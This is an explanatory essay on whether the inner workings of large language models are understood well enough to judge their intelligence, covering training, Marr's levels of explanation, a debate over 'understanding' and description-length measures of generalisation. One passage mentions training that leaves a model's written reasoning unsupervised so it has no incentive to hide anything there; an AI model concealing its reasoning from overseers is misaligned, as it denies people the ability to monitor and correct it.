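# Whether the internal workings of large language models are understood well enough to judge their intelligence

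## What is a language model, and what would it mean to understand one?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. When OpenAI launched the LLM GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may come to date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Gary Marcus replied the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that scientists know too little about how the system works for him to be confident about what it can and cannot do.

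AGI means a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ on whether to judge this by performance, efficiency in learning or inner workings. A system's intelligence is what it can work out and how well it copes with new situations. Whether it is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all, is a separate question. A discovery about how a model adds two numbers, for example, is evidence about its intelligence but not about its consciousness. Brockman's claim and Marcus's doubt are both about ability.

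People write some parts of an LLM, and the other parts come out of training. This helps make sense of Marcus's complaint, which may sound odd because OpenAI's own staff built the system.

### How a model turns text into a prediction

Computers calculate with numbers, so the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. One common scheme, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns these into 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). A separate program builds the list of tokens from the frequency of character sequences in a large body of text. The list usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens to Agents*. Barolo also notes that, until recently, LLMs would confidently miscount the letter r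 in "strawberry", because they received the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters.

The numbers then go into a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. Nearly all current LLMs use a design called the transformer. It first looks up a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Training tends to give similar lists to tokens that appear in similar contexts, so "cat" ends up near "dog" and far from "democracy". A stack of layers then revises these lists. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, and a second operation transforms each token's list on its own. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose list may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal traces if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

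At the end, the network produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

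Every step in this chain multiplies and adds using a fixed set of numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Two trained models of the same design differ only in their weights. Before training, the weights are random and the model's predictions are useless.

### How training sets the weights

Training uses a measure of how bad each prediction is, called the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 after processing the first five words, the loss is 2 bits, because 0.25 is 1/2 × 1/2. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. A probability of 0.01 would give a loss of about 6.6 bits,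 so the loss is high when the model is confident in a wrong token.

The loss for a whole text is the average loss over all its predictions. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, a programming tutorial, shows this in a few lines of code. A text of five tokens yields four predictions, because the model predicts each token after the first from the ones before it. Developers can train on so much text because the correct answers are already in it, so no person has to mark the predictions. Dolma, a public collection that Barolo describes, holds three trillion tokens, about 85 per cent of them from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages.

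Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, it uses calculus to find a slope, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For example, if a weight is 0.80, its slope is 2 bits per unit and the step size is 0.01, the procedure subtracts 0.02. The weight becomes 0.78, and the loss falls by roughly 0.04 bits. A training program updates all the weights together, then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

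The researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete LLM small enough for one person to follow. The walkthrough *Karpathy's MicroGPT* describes its training on 32,000 names. Its vocabulary has 27 tokens, which are the 26 letters and a marker for the start of a name. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to all 27 tokens has a loss of about 4.8 bits. After 1,000 training steps, the loss falls to about 3.4 bits, which is the uncertainty of choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens. The model has learned something about names, but we can't tell what from the loss alone.

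At any scale, this first stage produces a model that continues text, which is not the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. They adjust the weights using examples of instructions with good responses, and then using human raters' preferences between outputs. A more recent stage trains the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This stage uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics exercise with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests, and makes outputs that end in a correct answer more likely.

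In this last stage, people mostly reward the model for correct answers rather than teach it a method. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company tries to reward only the outcome and leave the written reasoning unsupervised, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. The checkable answer therefore plays much the same role as the next token did earlier. It specifies what the model should output, and gradient descent finds some setting of the weights that produces it.

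### What people write and what nobody writes

Karpathy's program is about 200 lines of ordinary Python. It contains the data set, the tokenizer, the calculation of slopes, the network's design, the rule for updating the weights, and the loops that train the model and run it. He says this is the full algorithmic content, and "everything else is just efficiency". That somewhat overstates it, since a commercial system also needs the later training stages and a great deal of engineering to run across thousands of chips. But even there, people write the architecture, the objective and the training code, and they choose the data. Anyone who has the files can inspect all of it.

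Nobody writes the values of the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that recognises images, but after training the network consists of millions of numbers. They teach students to understand the code, but write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Pachocki says something similar about his own company's products, describing AI as "grown more than designed".

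This gap is separate from the one created by commercial secrecy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and disclose little about the training data. Other developers publish their weights, and a few projects publish everything. Barolo gives the example of OLMo 2, a family of models released with data, code and training logs. OpenAI could supply some of the information Marcus lacks about Astra by opening its files, but not all of it. A researcher working on OLMo 2 can look up any weight and search the training documents, but won't find an explanation in either of how the model does what it does.

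### Three levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to specify what is missing. In a 1982 book, he argued that fully understanding any information-processing system requires three levels of description. The computational level covers what task the system performs and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system performs it, including the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Keller and Eisenmann apply the scheme to LLMs, but it is easier to grasp with a conventional chess program, in which a programmer wrote every line.

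The program's task is to choose a good move in any position. Its implementation is code, perhaps in C++, running on a processor. Its method is the procedure the code follows to do the task, and many methods are possible. One program might hold an enormous table of positions with a recommended move for each. Another might try every line of play three moves deep, count the pieces each side has left, and choose the line with the best count.

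These programs perform the same task and could run on the same laptop, but they fail in different situations. An opponent can beat the program with the table by playing a few strange moves early on, because a table can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible positions, and outside those the program has nothing to base its moves on. The searching program can handle strange moves, but its search stops at the third move, so it will capture a rook even if doing so leads to disaster on the fourth. Someone who tested both programs only on well-known openings might see identical moves from each and conclude that they were equally good.

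Knowing a program's task and hardware is not enough to work out its method. This hardly matters for the chess program, because a programmer chose the method and anyone can read it in the code. An LLM's method is not written in its code. People know the top level, at least in the sense that they wrote down the objective, and they know the bottom level, which is matrix multiplication on chips. The middle level, the method, is whatever gradient descent found. Keller and Eisenmann point out that LLMs keep showing capabilities that researchers fail to predict from the objective, the data and the architecture together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those three already contain the explanation.

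Given "73 + 37 =", a model answers 110. It may have stored that answer from its training text, or its weights may implement some procedure for adding. Reproducing a stored item is called memorisation, and performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data is called generalisation. Either could produce the answer 110, but a model that had only memorised sums would fail on ones that no web page contains. The same uncertainty applies to far more impressive outputs, where it is much harder to be sure which cases are new.

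### How much understanding would be enough

Having every number in a network is not the same as understanding it. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) borrows a test of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, which is whether one can say something about a network's behaviour without simulating it in detail. By that test, running an LLM to find out what it will do shows no understanding, however accurate the result.

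Lillicrap and Kording set a higher standard for understanding. They hold that, so far at least, people understand only what they can describe compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go. For Lillicrap and Kording, a satisfactory account of a trained network would be a language in which people could write an equally capable network directly, without training. They doubt that such a language exists for systems with broad abilities, because these systems must contain so many facts that can't be worked out from principles. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them. Their argument is a conjecture, and they say it may be wrong. It is strongest against the idea that an entire model could have a short description.

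Judging what a model can do may not require a complete account of how it works. For example, an opponent who knows only that a chess program "searches three moves deep and counts the pieces" can't predict its next move without doing the same search. But the opponent can infer that unfamiliar openings won't help, that a trap needs to be four moves long, and that the program's success in the opening will carry over to positions nobody has played before. Similarly, an account of an LLM could leave out nearly all of its stored facts and still be enough to determine whether the weights hold a general procedure for a given kind of problem or a large collection of answers.

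## Do we understand these models because we built them?

Some scientists deny that anything important is missing from present knowledge of neural networks. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026), a preprint released before peer review, argues that experts already understand these systems because people designed and built them. It also objects to the way others talk about AI, including a 2023 open letter's phrase "powerful digital minds that no one – not even their creators – can understand".

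They call this attitude mysterianism, after the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They think it is inappropriate at best and malicious at worst to apply that idea to a machine built by engineers.

### The case that builders understand what they build

According to Guest and colleagues, people know the structure of any neural network, because they designed it, and they know what it is for. They also know the mathematical function it is supposed to approximate, meaning which outputs should go with which inputs. For an LLM, that function pairs each passage of training text with the token that comes next.

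The preprint then argues from a single unit of a neural network to the whole. A unit does nearly the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities. Suppose a teacher wants to use a student's hours of study and sleep to estimate the probability that the student will pass an exam. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a number *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). If the weights are 0.5 for study and 0.25 for sleep and the constant is −4, a student who studied for 6 hours and slept for 8 has a *z* of 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which gives a probability of about 0.73.

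Nobody finds this calculation mysterious. Guest and colleagues ask what difference it makes to have hundreds or thousands of units if we understand one. The units in an LLM use slightly different formulas, and attention involves some further arithmetic, but the argument doesn't depend on those details because every step is about as simple as this one.

Guest and colleagues reject the common argument that the surprising behaviour of LLMs proves nobody understands them. They answer that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways that people can't predict or control. Their example is a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists can't forecast its motion for long, because a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a completely different path. But they know its equations, so it would be odd to say that they don't understand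 it.

In the preprint, Guest and colleagues do accept that the data "compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model" are unknown. They regard a neural network as similar to a database because both hold data about the world and neither embodies any understanding of it.

### What one unit can't do

Alon Zakai, a software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation, replied in *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level* (2026). He agrees that people know the top and bottom of Marr's three levels, the task and the arithmetic, but objects that they don't know the procedure in between. Knowing how one unit works isn't enough to work out that procedure, he argues, because a network can compute things that a single unit can't.

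A lamp over a staircase with a switch at each end shows why. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off, so if the lamp is off when both switches are down, it is on when exactly one is up. Let *x* and *y* be the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and suppose that a unit turns the lamp on when *ax* + *by* + *c* is above zero. The lamp must be off when both switches are down, so *c* can't be above zero. It must be on when either switch alone is up, so *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* must both be above zero, and so must their sum, *a* + *b* + 2*c*. Since *c* is zero or negative, *a* + *b* + *c* is at least as large as that sum, so it is above zero too. But then the lamp is on when both switches are up, which is wrong, so no choice of weights lets a single unit control the lamp.

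Three units can work out whether the lamp should be on. In this simplified version, each unit outputs 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Unit P computes *x* + *y* − 0.5, so it outputs 1 when at least one switch is up. Unit Q computes *x* + *y* − 1.5, so it outputs 1 only when both are up. The last unit computes P − Q − 0.5, which is above zero only when P is 1 and Q is 0. This happens when exactly one switch is up, which is when the lamp should be on.

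If we change only the weight that multiplies Q from −1 to 0, the lamp will stay on when both switches are up. The structure and the type of unit are unchanged, so someone who knew only those would have to look at the weights to tell which rule the lamp follows.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) traces the power of combined units back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of very simple model neurons could perform all logical functions. The three-unit example supports both sides to some extent. As Guest and colleagues insist, nothing magical happens when the units combine, and with three units anyone can read the rule from the weights. But nobody can yet read the rules from the billions of weights in an LLM.

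### What a network could compute and what it does compute

Guest and colleagues also describe neural networks as "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations, which are patterns in what tends to occur together. Zakai replies with well-known mathematical results about what networks can compute.

In 1989, George Cybenko proved that a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, to any accuracy, if the layer is large enough. This property is called universality. The reason it holds is easiest to see with one input. If one unit switches on sharply when the input passes 3 and another when it passes 4, subtracting the second output from the first gives roughly 1 between 3 and 4 and roughly 0 everywhere else. Enough of these narrow blocks, each multiplied by a suitable height, can trace any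 continuous curve, as the bars of a chart can.

Other results concern Turing completeness, which is the ability to carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. A transformer can't do this in one pass, because its number of layers limits how many steps it can take. But an LLM that writes out intermediate results and reads them back as input can take more steps. Zakai cites a 2025 proof by Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues that some transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

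These proofs refute the claim that neural networks can provide only correlations, if it is about all possible networks. They don't show what any particular trained model does, because they prove only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may never find them. Zakai accepts this. He says that a given network may be too small to run a given algorithm, and that nobody knows whether training searches the space of all algorithms.

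Universality is also weaker evidence of sophistication than it may sound. The network made of narrow blocks stores one height for each small range of inputs and returns that height for any input in the range. It is a lookup table, which retrieves a stored reply for each input and does no further computation. A network can therefore approximate any continuous function without containing anything people would call a method.

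The performance of trained networks is better evidence. Zakai points out that a single logistic regression can't even identify the legal moves in chess, while trained networks play at expert level. These networks learn from far more games than they could store, so they must be doing something other than recalling positions, but we can't tell what from their results.

A defender of the preprint could say that this "something" is still statistics. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, accepts that description and says that LLMs are literally "glorified autocomplete". But Gyges finds "just statistics" misleading, because most people who hear the word imagine one or two numbers, and an LLM has billions, all connected. The description tells you almost nothing about a particular LLM, just as knowing that rivers are water tells you almost nothing about a particular river.

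### Whether the unknown part is data

To explain why they think the data is what matters, Guest and colleagues compare a library of paper documents with a digital version that readers can search using a database query language such as SQL. A researcher who uses the digital library wants to learn about the documents, not about the paper or the query language.

Zakai agrees about the library. But people invented SQL, wrote down how it works and use it with many different databases, whereas a neural network retrieves what it holds by a method of its own that nobody wrote.

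He imagines a database that lists chess positions and who went on to win from each. Its developer adds a hidden feature. If a user asks about a position that isn't in the database, the program looks two moves ahead and reports a win if every line of play ends in a win for the same player. Otherwise it reports a draw. The user sees only the answer, and can't tell whether the program found it in the records or worked it out, or how many moves ahead it looked. Even someone who had memorised every position in the database wouldn't know how the program would handle a new one.

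The text used to train an LLM takes up far more space than the model does, so the model can't keep all of it word for word. It has to compress the text, and any method of compression is an algorithm. For example, a chess network might reduce each position to the total value of each side's pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This loses information about where the pieces stand, but it lets the network evaluate positions that weren't in its training data. Another network could learn from the same games and keep track of whether the king is in danger, and the two would make different mistakes, which nobody could predict from the training data alone.

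Guest and colleagues therefore concede more than they seem to when they say that people don't understand the compressed data inside a model. If nobody knows how the model compressed the data, nobody knows how it will treat cases that the data didn't include. Zakai regards the "data" and "algorithm" descriptions as equivalent for this reason. He is right that the "data" description doesn't remove the question that the "algorithm" description raises. But he hasn't shown that the algorithms in LLMs are impressive. His argument would apply equally to a model that mostly stored passages and made small adjustments to them.

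### Whether knowing the parts explains the whole

People can know the parts of something without understanding the whole. Physicists, for example, knew the laws of colliding balls long before they could explain how gases behave. In the nineteenth century they developed statistical mechanics, which explains the pressure of a gas as the average effect of huge numbers of molecules hitting the walls of its container. This added to their understanding without changing the rule for a single collision. Zakai uses this example to explain what changes when there are thousands of units.

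However, the precedent doesn't show that a similarly neat theory of LLMs exists. Physicists can use averages because the molecules of a gas are much alike, so it doesn't matter which of them hits the wall. Units in a trained network aren't interchangeable in this way. In the staircase example, changing one weight changed the rule.

Like Lillicrap and Kording, Gyges suspects that some models can't be explained by anything shorter than the model itself. If training wastes no part of a model, an explanation that leaves out any part would be wrong. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) also warns that complex systems don't easily reduce to simple mechanisms.

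A 2022 essay on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic researchers publish their work, is more hopeful. It compares a network's weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer produces from a programmer's code. A compiled operating system is enormous, but people can often work out what it does eventually. The comparison may be too favourable, because programmers divided the operating system into parts with separate jobs before compiling it, and nobody did this for an LLM's weights.

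The double pendulum is a less helpful comparison, because unpredictability isn't really the problem with LLMs. Anyone who copies a model's weights and fixes the random choices it uses to pick tokens can predict its output by running the copy. But they lack the sort of general knowledge that physicists have about the pendulum. Physicists can tell from the equations that small swings will be fairly regular and large ones chaotic, and that the pendulum won't rise higher than its energy allows.

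The pendulum's equations pass Feynman's test, since physicists can say something about the motion without simulating it. An LLM's training code does much worse, since no one can read it and work out what poem the model will write about bees, or how it will keep to a metre. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, applies a similar test but still thinks it would be wrong to call neural networks literal black boxes, because their makers know so much about their internal structure.

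### How much of the dispute is about a word

Guest and colleagues complain that "understanding" is not a technical term in these debates, and that people use it to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. They have a point, because the open letter's wording suggests that no one can understand these models, which is a stronger claim than that researchers do not currently understand them. Zakai agrees that a chief executive may say such things to raise the company's value, and that not knowing how a model works is no reason to think it is conscious.

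Researchers who study the insides of networks often mean something more specific by "understanding". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. People who know only the architecture and the objective can partly meet this standard. For example, they can predict from how tokens work that a model will have trouble counting letters. But they can't say how the model solves an algebra problem, or which algebra problems it will get wrong.

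The word "mechanism" causes similar confusion. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a definition from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who say a mechanism performs a function because of its parts, what those parts do, and how they are organised. The builders of an LLM know its basic parts and the arithmetic each part does. In that sense, Guest and colleagues are right to say the mechanism is known. But the builders usually don't know which parts matter for a particular ability, such as translating a sentence, or how those parts work together.

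In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call it the "Re-description Fallacy" to try to determine what an LLM can do by describing it as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication. Both descriptions are true of a model that has learned to add and of one that has only memorised sums, so neither description can distinguish the two. This is a problem for Guest and colleagues when they move from describing what people know about networks to claiming that networks can provide only correlations.

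Robin Hill, a computer science lecturer at the University of Wyoming, offers another reason to think the mystery is exaggerated. In a 2023 post on the Communications of the ACM blog, Hill calls deep learning a "white box" and says people are puzzled because they look inside for their own concepts. They expect a network that recognises dogs to have a node for wet noses, and when they can't find one, they conclude that nobody knows how the network works. But people in past Western societies explained personality in terms of blood, bile and phlegm, and no one would expect a network to contain those.

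This is a good warning about how to interpret a failed search, but we still need to look. A network might recognise dogs by something that has no name in any language, and it would still matter whether that thing was part of the dog or part of the lawn behind it, because a network that relied on the lawn would fail to recognise a dog indoors.

Whatever people decide to call understanding, the factual question of which procedures training produced remains. Zakai gives an example of how little the known facts help answer it. An LLM received a short scene from a fantasy novel, in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik to run, and it correctly described what was happening. The name is so strange that it almost certainly wasn't in the training text. The model may have a procedure that treats a name as a variable, so that any name can fill the same place, just as any number can replace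 *x* in algebra. Or it may have learned from so many similar scenes that it can describe this one using only the surrounding words.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus predicted that any robust system would turn out to have some way of assigning values to variables and performing operations on them. But he added that for any given network, "we can't tell unless we look".

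## What is the trade-off between data and code?

In programmers' terms, a general procedure for handling names like Crevyzik is code, and a store of similar scenes is data. A program can store its answers or compute them, and the more it computes, the less it needs to store.

People talk about neural networks trading data for code in three senses, which are easy to confuse. One sense is about how people build software. To block junk email, a programmer can write rules, such as rejecting any message that contains "free prize", or can collect thousands of messages marked as junk or not junk and train a network on them. LLM developers supply examples instead of writing rules.

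Another sense of the trade-off concerns how to write information down. Someone who has to send a long list of numbers can send either the list itself or a short program that prints most of the numbers correctly, plus corrections for the rest. A program that gets more of the numbers right needs fewer corrections.

Training may leave memorized items, reusable procedures or a mixture of both in a network's weights. We can't tell which from the fact that developers supplied examples, because a network could turn examples into either. But a list of items and a program both have a length in bits, so in principle we can measure which the weights hold by finding the shortest way to write the information down.

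### The shortest total description

In 1978, Jorma Rissanen proposed that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description of it. This is the principle of minimum description length. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, write the total as

L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data, D, for someone who already has the model. A model that predicts the data perfectly makes L(D|M) zero, but the model itself may be very long. With no model, L(M) is zero, but the data has to be written out in full.

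L(D|M) is the training loss summed over all the data. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that word is 2 bits, which is also the number of bits needed to send it to someone with a copy of the model. Arithmetic coding extends this to whole texts. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. The sender keeps the slice for the symbol that actually comes next, divides it in the same way for the following symbol, and repeats this until the text ends. The sender then transmits a binary fraction inside the last slice.

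*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word "AIXI". A has a probability of 0.45, so the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.45. I then narrows it to between 0.09 and 0.36. Likely symbols leave a wider range, and specifying a number within a wider range takes fewer digits. The length of the encoded message is within a couple of bits of the model's total loss, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

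### Adding numbers by list or by program

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are 1,000,000 sums, and each is one of the 1,999 numbers from 0 to 1,998, which takes about 11 bits to specify. A full table therefore takes about 11 million bits. If a program that adds takes 2,000 bits, Alice can send that instead, and Bob can work out every sum.

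The list is better when there are only a few sums to send. Fifty answers take 550 bits, much less than the program. The two are the same length at about 180 sums, and above that the program is shorter. Minimum description length therefore favours a procedure only when there is so much data that listing the answers would take more bits than writing the procedure down.

Now suppose the program gets 1 per cent of the sums wrong. Alice has to tell Bob which 10,000 of the million answers are wrong, which takes about 81,000 bits, and send the right ones, which takes another 110,000. The corrections come to about 190,000 bits, almost 100 times the length of a program that adds correctly, but the program and corrections together are still less than 2 per cent as long as the table. Someone who knew only that Alice had shrunk the data by 98 per cent couldn't conclude that her program added correctly.

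A program can also contain a table. Children memorise the 100 sums of single digits, learn a rule for carrying, and can then add numbers of any length. Storing the 100 answers takes about 430 bits. The procedure for adding longer numbers reuses these memorised answers, so finding stored items inside a system doesn't show that the system lacks a procedure.

In a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, the writer Ted Chiang imagined a text file with a million examples of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. He argued that the best way to compress it would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The calculator could reconstruct the file perfectly and also solve problems that were never in it. Good compression might therefore be a sign of understanding. Chiang didn't think the LLMs of the time had reached such understanding. He compared ChatGPT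 to a blurry JPEG, a compressed image that keeps the general look of a picture but loses detail.

His argument is about the greatest possible compression, but the program with 1 per cent errors already achieves most of the saving. A model could therefore compress arithmetic very well without having derived its principles.

There is also no general way to be sure that a description is the shortest. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is called its Kolmogorov complexity. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. But no method can compute this length for all data, because no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. A description length measured in practice is therefore only an upper limit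 on the Kolmogorov complexity, and someone may later find a shorter description.

### Why counting the weights doesn't work

The obvious way to get L(M) for a neural network is to count the bits in its weights. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each takes 16 million bits, more than the full table of sums. By this count, the network would be a worse description than the table even if it added perfectly.

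Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed how misleading the count is for real networks. They used two standard sets of labelled images: MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. Listing the labels takes about 199,000 bits for MNIST and 166,000 for CIFAR-10. Writing out the weights of networks that classify the images, at 32 bits per weight, takes more than 8.6 million bits for MNIST and 428 million for CIFAR-10. Yet the networks correctly classified 98.4 per cent of MNIST images and 92.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images that weren't in their training data, whereas a list of the training labels can't classify new images at all.

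The count overstates a network's complexity because many different sets of weights compute the same thing. Rounding the weights, or changing some of them, often leaves the outputs the same. Ordinary compression software doesn't detect this. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the weights of a transformer with 38 million of them, the file shrank only to 92 per cent of its size. Methods that shrink a trained network by removing or rounding weights do better, but in the results that Blier and Ollivier collected, they still needed more than 400,000 bits for MNIST, twice as many as the list of labels. Training a network by adjusting only 290 numbers reduced the description of the weights to about 9,300 bits, but that network classified only 90 per cent of images correctly.

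### Measuring how fast a model learns

Alice can avoid sending the weights at all. Suppose she and Bob have the same untrained network, training program and questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the first answer, encoded using the untrained network's predictions. Bob decodes it, and they both train their networks on it. She then encodes the second answer using the updated network, and they continue until Bob has every answer. By then, he also has the same trained network as Alice.

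This is called prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential". The total code length is the sum of the network's losses on every item, each measured before the network trains on that item.

Suppose Alice sends Bob half of the million sums in random order, and they use a network that learns to add after 500 examples. The first 500 answers take about 11 bits each and the rest take almost none, so the total is about 5,500 bits. If the network only memorises, each new answer takes 11 bits however many it has already stored, and the total is 5.5 million bits. Both networks end with zero loss on the sums they trained on, so we can't tell them apart by their final training loss, but their prequential totals differ by a factor of 1,000.

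*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) pictures the model's share of the total as an area on a graph. The graph plots the loss on each new item against the number of items so far. The area under the curve is the prequential length, and the part of it above the final loss estimates the model's own description length. This part is small when a network learns a simple rule, because its loss drops quickly.

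The prequential total leaves out the length of the learner's description, which includes the network's design and the training program. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that this length must be added to get a true upper limit on the length of the shortest description. The addition may be small, since Karpathy's entire LLM program is about 200 lines long. But if a designer built an adding machine into the network, the prequential total would be close to zero because of the design rather than the training.

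Slow learning can also make a simple model look complicated. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) points out that the estimate of the model's share of the total is accurate only when prequential coding compresses the data and the model well together. In one of Blier and Ollivier's tests, the network needed fewer bits per label than a plain list after 1,000 photographs, but its early predictions had been so poor that its total didn't fall below the list's until 5,000.

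### What early measurements found

Blier and Ollivier used prequential coding to compress the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of their original length, with a network that classified 99.5 per cent of new images correctly. They compressed the CIFAR-10 labels to 45,300 bits, or 27 per cent of their original length, with 93.3 per cent accuracy. These networks had found real regularities in the images, even though they had far more weights than there were labels.

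A large network can memorise random labels and reach 100 per cent accuracy on its training images, but no method can compress those labels much. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 1,000 random lists has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the list itself. A short prequential code therefore shows that a network has learned something general, which a perfect score on training data does not.

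Delétang and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023. They compressed one gigabyte of English Wikipedia with several compressors and calculated the compressed size as a percentage of the original, both with and without including the weights. Gzip and LZMA2 are ordinary compression programs, and Chinchilla is an LLM from Google DeepMind.

| Compressor | Weights left out | Weights counted |
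|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla with 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla is by far the best compressor if Bob already has it. If he doesn't, Alice must send him 140 gigabytes of weights to save less than one gigabyte of text. At these rates, she would need to send about 580 gigabytes of similar text for Chinchilla to match gzip. The training collection Dolma, which has three trillion tokens, is many times larger, so a model of this size can save more data than its weights take up when it compresses as much text as developers use for training.

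The small transformer did well even with its weights counted, but it had trained on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file and could not compress other kinds of data. It more than doubled the size of photographs. Chinchilla, which had trained on text, compressed photographs to 48 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 21 per cent, better than PNG, a format designed for images, and FLAC, one designed for audio. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent, but the ranking is the same.

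Chinchilla is unlikely to have memorised these images and recordings. Its compression improved over the course of each 2,048-byte piece, so it was probably using patterns from the earlier part of a piece to predict the rest. This is good evidence that the weights contain something reusable, although we can't tell what it is from the compression rate.

### Training networks to have short descriptions

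If the shortest description of some data often contains a general procedure, developers could try training networks to minimise the total description length instead of the loss alone. Researchers have tested this only on small networks.

Shaw and colleagues prove that suitable training objectives exist for transformer encoders, which read a whole input at once. As the limits on layers and input length rise, the shortest description of the data under such an objective becomes as short as the best possible combination of a program and the data it leaves unexplained, to within a constant. They prove this by constructing weights that make a transformer run any given program, then counting only the program's length when measuring the weights.

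They also tested a version of the objective that gradient descent can use. The task was parity, working out whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained a very narrow 42-layer transformer on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, then tested it on strings of 21 to 40 digits. With ordinary training, it got every training string right but only 56.4 per cent of the longer ones, where guessing would get about half. With the new objective, it got 60.4 per cent of the longer strings right, and its weights took 2.8 million bits to describe.

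The researchers then set the weights by hand to make the transformer go through the string and track whether the count was odd or even. These weights took about 870 bits to describe, and the transformer using them got every longer string right. Each of the 100,000 training answers is either "odd" or "even", so a list of them takes at most 100,000 bits. The trained network's description was 28 times longer than the list, and the handmade one was over 100 times shorter. The general procedure scored better on the objective, as it should, but gradient descent failed to find it.

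*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) started with networks that already had the right procedure. Regularisation means adding a penalty to the loss to discourage a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The usual penalties, L1 and L2, add up the absolute values or squares of the weights, so they favour small weights. But a small number can still hold a lot of information. In principle, a network could store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight. Abudy and colleagues instead penalised the number of bits needed to describe the network, with each weight written as a fraction. The weight 0.1 takes few bits because it is 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 takes more because it is 1,117/50,000.

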